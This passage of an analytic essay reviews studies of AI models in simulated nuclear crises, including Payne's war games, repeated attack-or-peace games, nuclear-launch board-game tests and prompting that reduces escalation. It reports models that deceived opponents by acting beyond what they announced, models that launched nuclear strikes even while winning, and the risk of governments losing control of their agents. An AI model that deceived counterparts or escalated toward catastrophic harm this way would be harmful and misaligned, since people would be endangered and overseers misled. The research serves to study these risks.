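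On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Payne gave each option a value from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear moves carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that made them more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

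The values show how far the predictions missed. All-out conventional war is worth 100 and a limited nuclear strike 450.

| Model | Average error | Average lean | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | Too high by 6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | Too low by 43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | Too high by 55 | 51% | 8% |

The models were right, or nearly right, more than half the time. Their worst misses were rare but large enough to lose a game. The ranking is less certain, because Gemini mostly played games with deadlines, where behaviour changed suddenly, while Claude mostly played games without them. The figures would also be easier to interpret if they were compared with the score of a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move.

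Deadlines changed GPT-5.2 most. In games without a deadline, it lost all four of its contests with other models, and the median of its highest moves was 175, the value of moving nuclear weapons forward. With deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight, and the median rose to 900. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline and two of six with one.

In one game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 of 12. It took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve and predicted a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy cities, and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but still predicted only another threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. Noticing the risk had not changed Gemini's forecast enough, even though Gemini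 had no minister to persuade.

*Shall we play a game*, Payne's paper from King's College London, reports that all three models built reputations and then exploited them. Claude usually did what it announced when little was at stake, but went further than announced in 60 to 70 per cent of its more serious moves. Its opponents could see this pattern but did not adapt. GPT-5.2 attributed it to "poor self-calibration". Payne reads this as a failure to imagine that an opponent might do it on purpose, which is close to mirror imaging.

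It is less clear that GPT-5.2 planned to exploit its reputation for restraint. It may simply have reacted when the deadline came, in which case its opponents had no hidden plan to discover.

### How far the games carry over

The rules explain some of this aggression. Payne's game rewarded the side that escalated further, and a win by nuclear attack counted the same as any other win. The scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening stories (in one, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive), so nobody can fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. Payne acknowledges this, and says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

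A simpler game supports the idea that deadlines matter. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two AI agents chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing. Each did best by attacking a peaceful opponent and worst by being peaceful when attacked, but both did better if neither attacked than if both did. War broke out in 65 per cent of games when the agents did not know how long the game would last, and in every game when they knew it would last ten periods. Standard theory predicts war when the length is known. In the last period neither agent has future peace to protect, so both should attack. Both can foresee this, so staying peaceful in the ninth period cannot secure peace in the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

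Letting the agents exchange messages cut the share of games that ended in war to 42.5 per cent, although nothing forced them to keep their promises. Both players seem to have been copies of the same model, yet in about half of the wars in the basic game, only one side attacked, so an agent that expected its copy to act as it did would often have been wrong.

A model's results in one game are a poor guide even to its behaviour in another. GPT-5.2 was also among the eight models that Jensen and colleagues tested, each of which recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers about crises. Touchent (*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, 2026) gave GPT-5.2 a single move in a board game in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the enemy could not retaliate. The model launched in at least 93 per cent of runs, even when it was already winning.

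Touchent also tested models newer than Payne's. Claude Opus 4.6, working in English, launched in 90 per cent of runs when it was losing and never when it was level or ahead. With the same English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. None of these studies covers the strongest models of autumn 2026 or compares the models with people given the same task.

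Users can change this behaviour fairly easily. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a 14-day war game among eight simulated nations, all played by Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. The nations' actions had an average escalation score of 6.37. Reducing the model's randomness almost to zero lowered the score to 3.33. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted lowered it to 2.76, a fall of 57 per cent. A 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered it by only 8 per cent.

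Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results show that a model's aggression in these games can be adjusted, but they tested only one model and did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. An agent that always chose peace would score very well and could still miss an invasion. The ease of adjustment is also a problem for an opponent, because Norland could change its agent's behaviour overnight with a sentence that Sudmark never sees.

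### The six causes for analysts and agents

The table compares good human analysts and leaders with AI systems much more capable than today's. Most of its judgments rest more on argument and history than on tests of AI.

| Cause | AI analyst advising people | AI agents deciding for both sides | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or ambiguous evidence | Reduced | Reduced, but each side still hides its plans | Fair: past cases show the gaps, but nobody has tested how many AI could fill |
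| Deception | Could improve or worsen | Could improve or worsen; models already mislead each other in games | Weak: no public test with realistic planted evidence |
| An opponent who has not yet decided | Left | Left, and perhaps worse if choices are partly random or easy to change | Strong in principle; repeated runs support it |
| Errors of inference | Reduced most | Reduced, though large misses remain in simulated crises | Good for public questions, weak for hidden attacks |
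| Organisational barriers | Reduced if the system may read every file | Mostly removed within each side, but the government may lose control of its agent | Weak: no published field trial |
| Leaders who do not listen | Mostly left | Removed where no leader has to approve, though an agent may not act on its own warning | Fair: many historical cases, few tests |

### Whether states can stand in for AI

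Someone could object that the failures of states may be poor evidence of how a single fast AI system would do, because states are slow, divided and forgetful bureaucracies. By October 1973 American analysts had forgotten their own explanation, from that spring, of why Egypt might attack. Golikov altered his reports because he was afraid of Stalin. Such a system, with the whole file in front of it, would have no rival agency, no career to protect and no reason to forget what it had written months earlier.

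This objection is right about a large part of the record, including most of what went wrong inside Israel's army in 2023 and much of what went wrong in Moscow in 1941. It also means that nobody can apply states' failure rate to AI.

But deception, missing evidence and undecided opponents can cause failures even without a bureaucracy. Saddam's behaviour would have misled a lone analyst reading the Iraq file as well as a committee. The ideal Bayesian analyst in the alert game works alone, and half of the attacks still surprised it. Payne's models also reasoned alone, and they misjudged each other badly at the worst moments, although Payne had designed their memories to lose some information and later models may do better.
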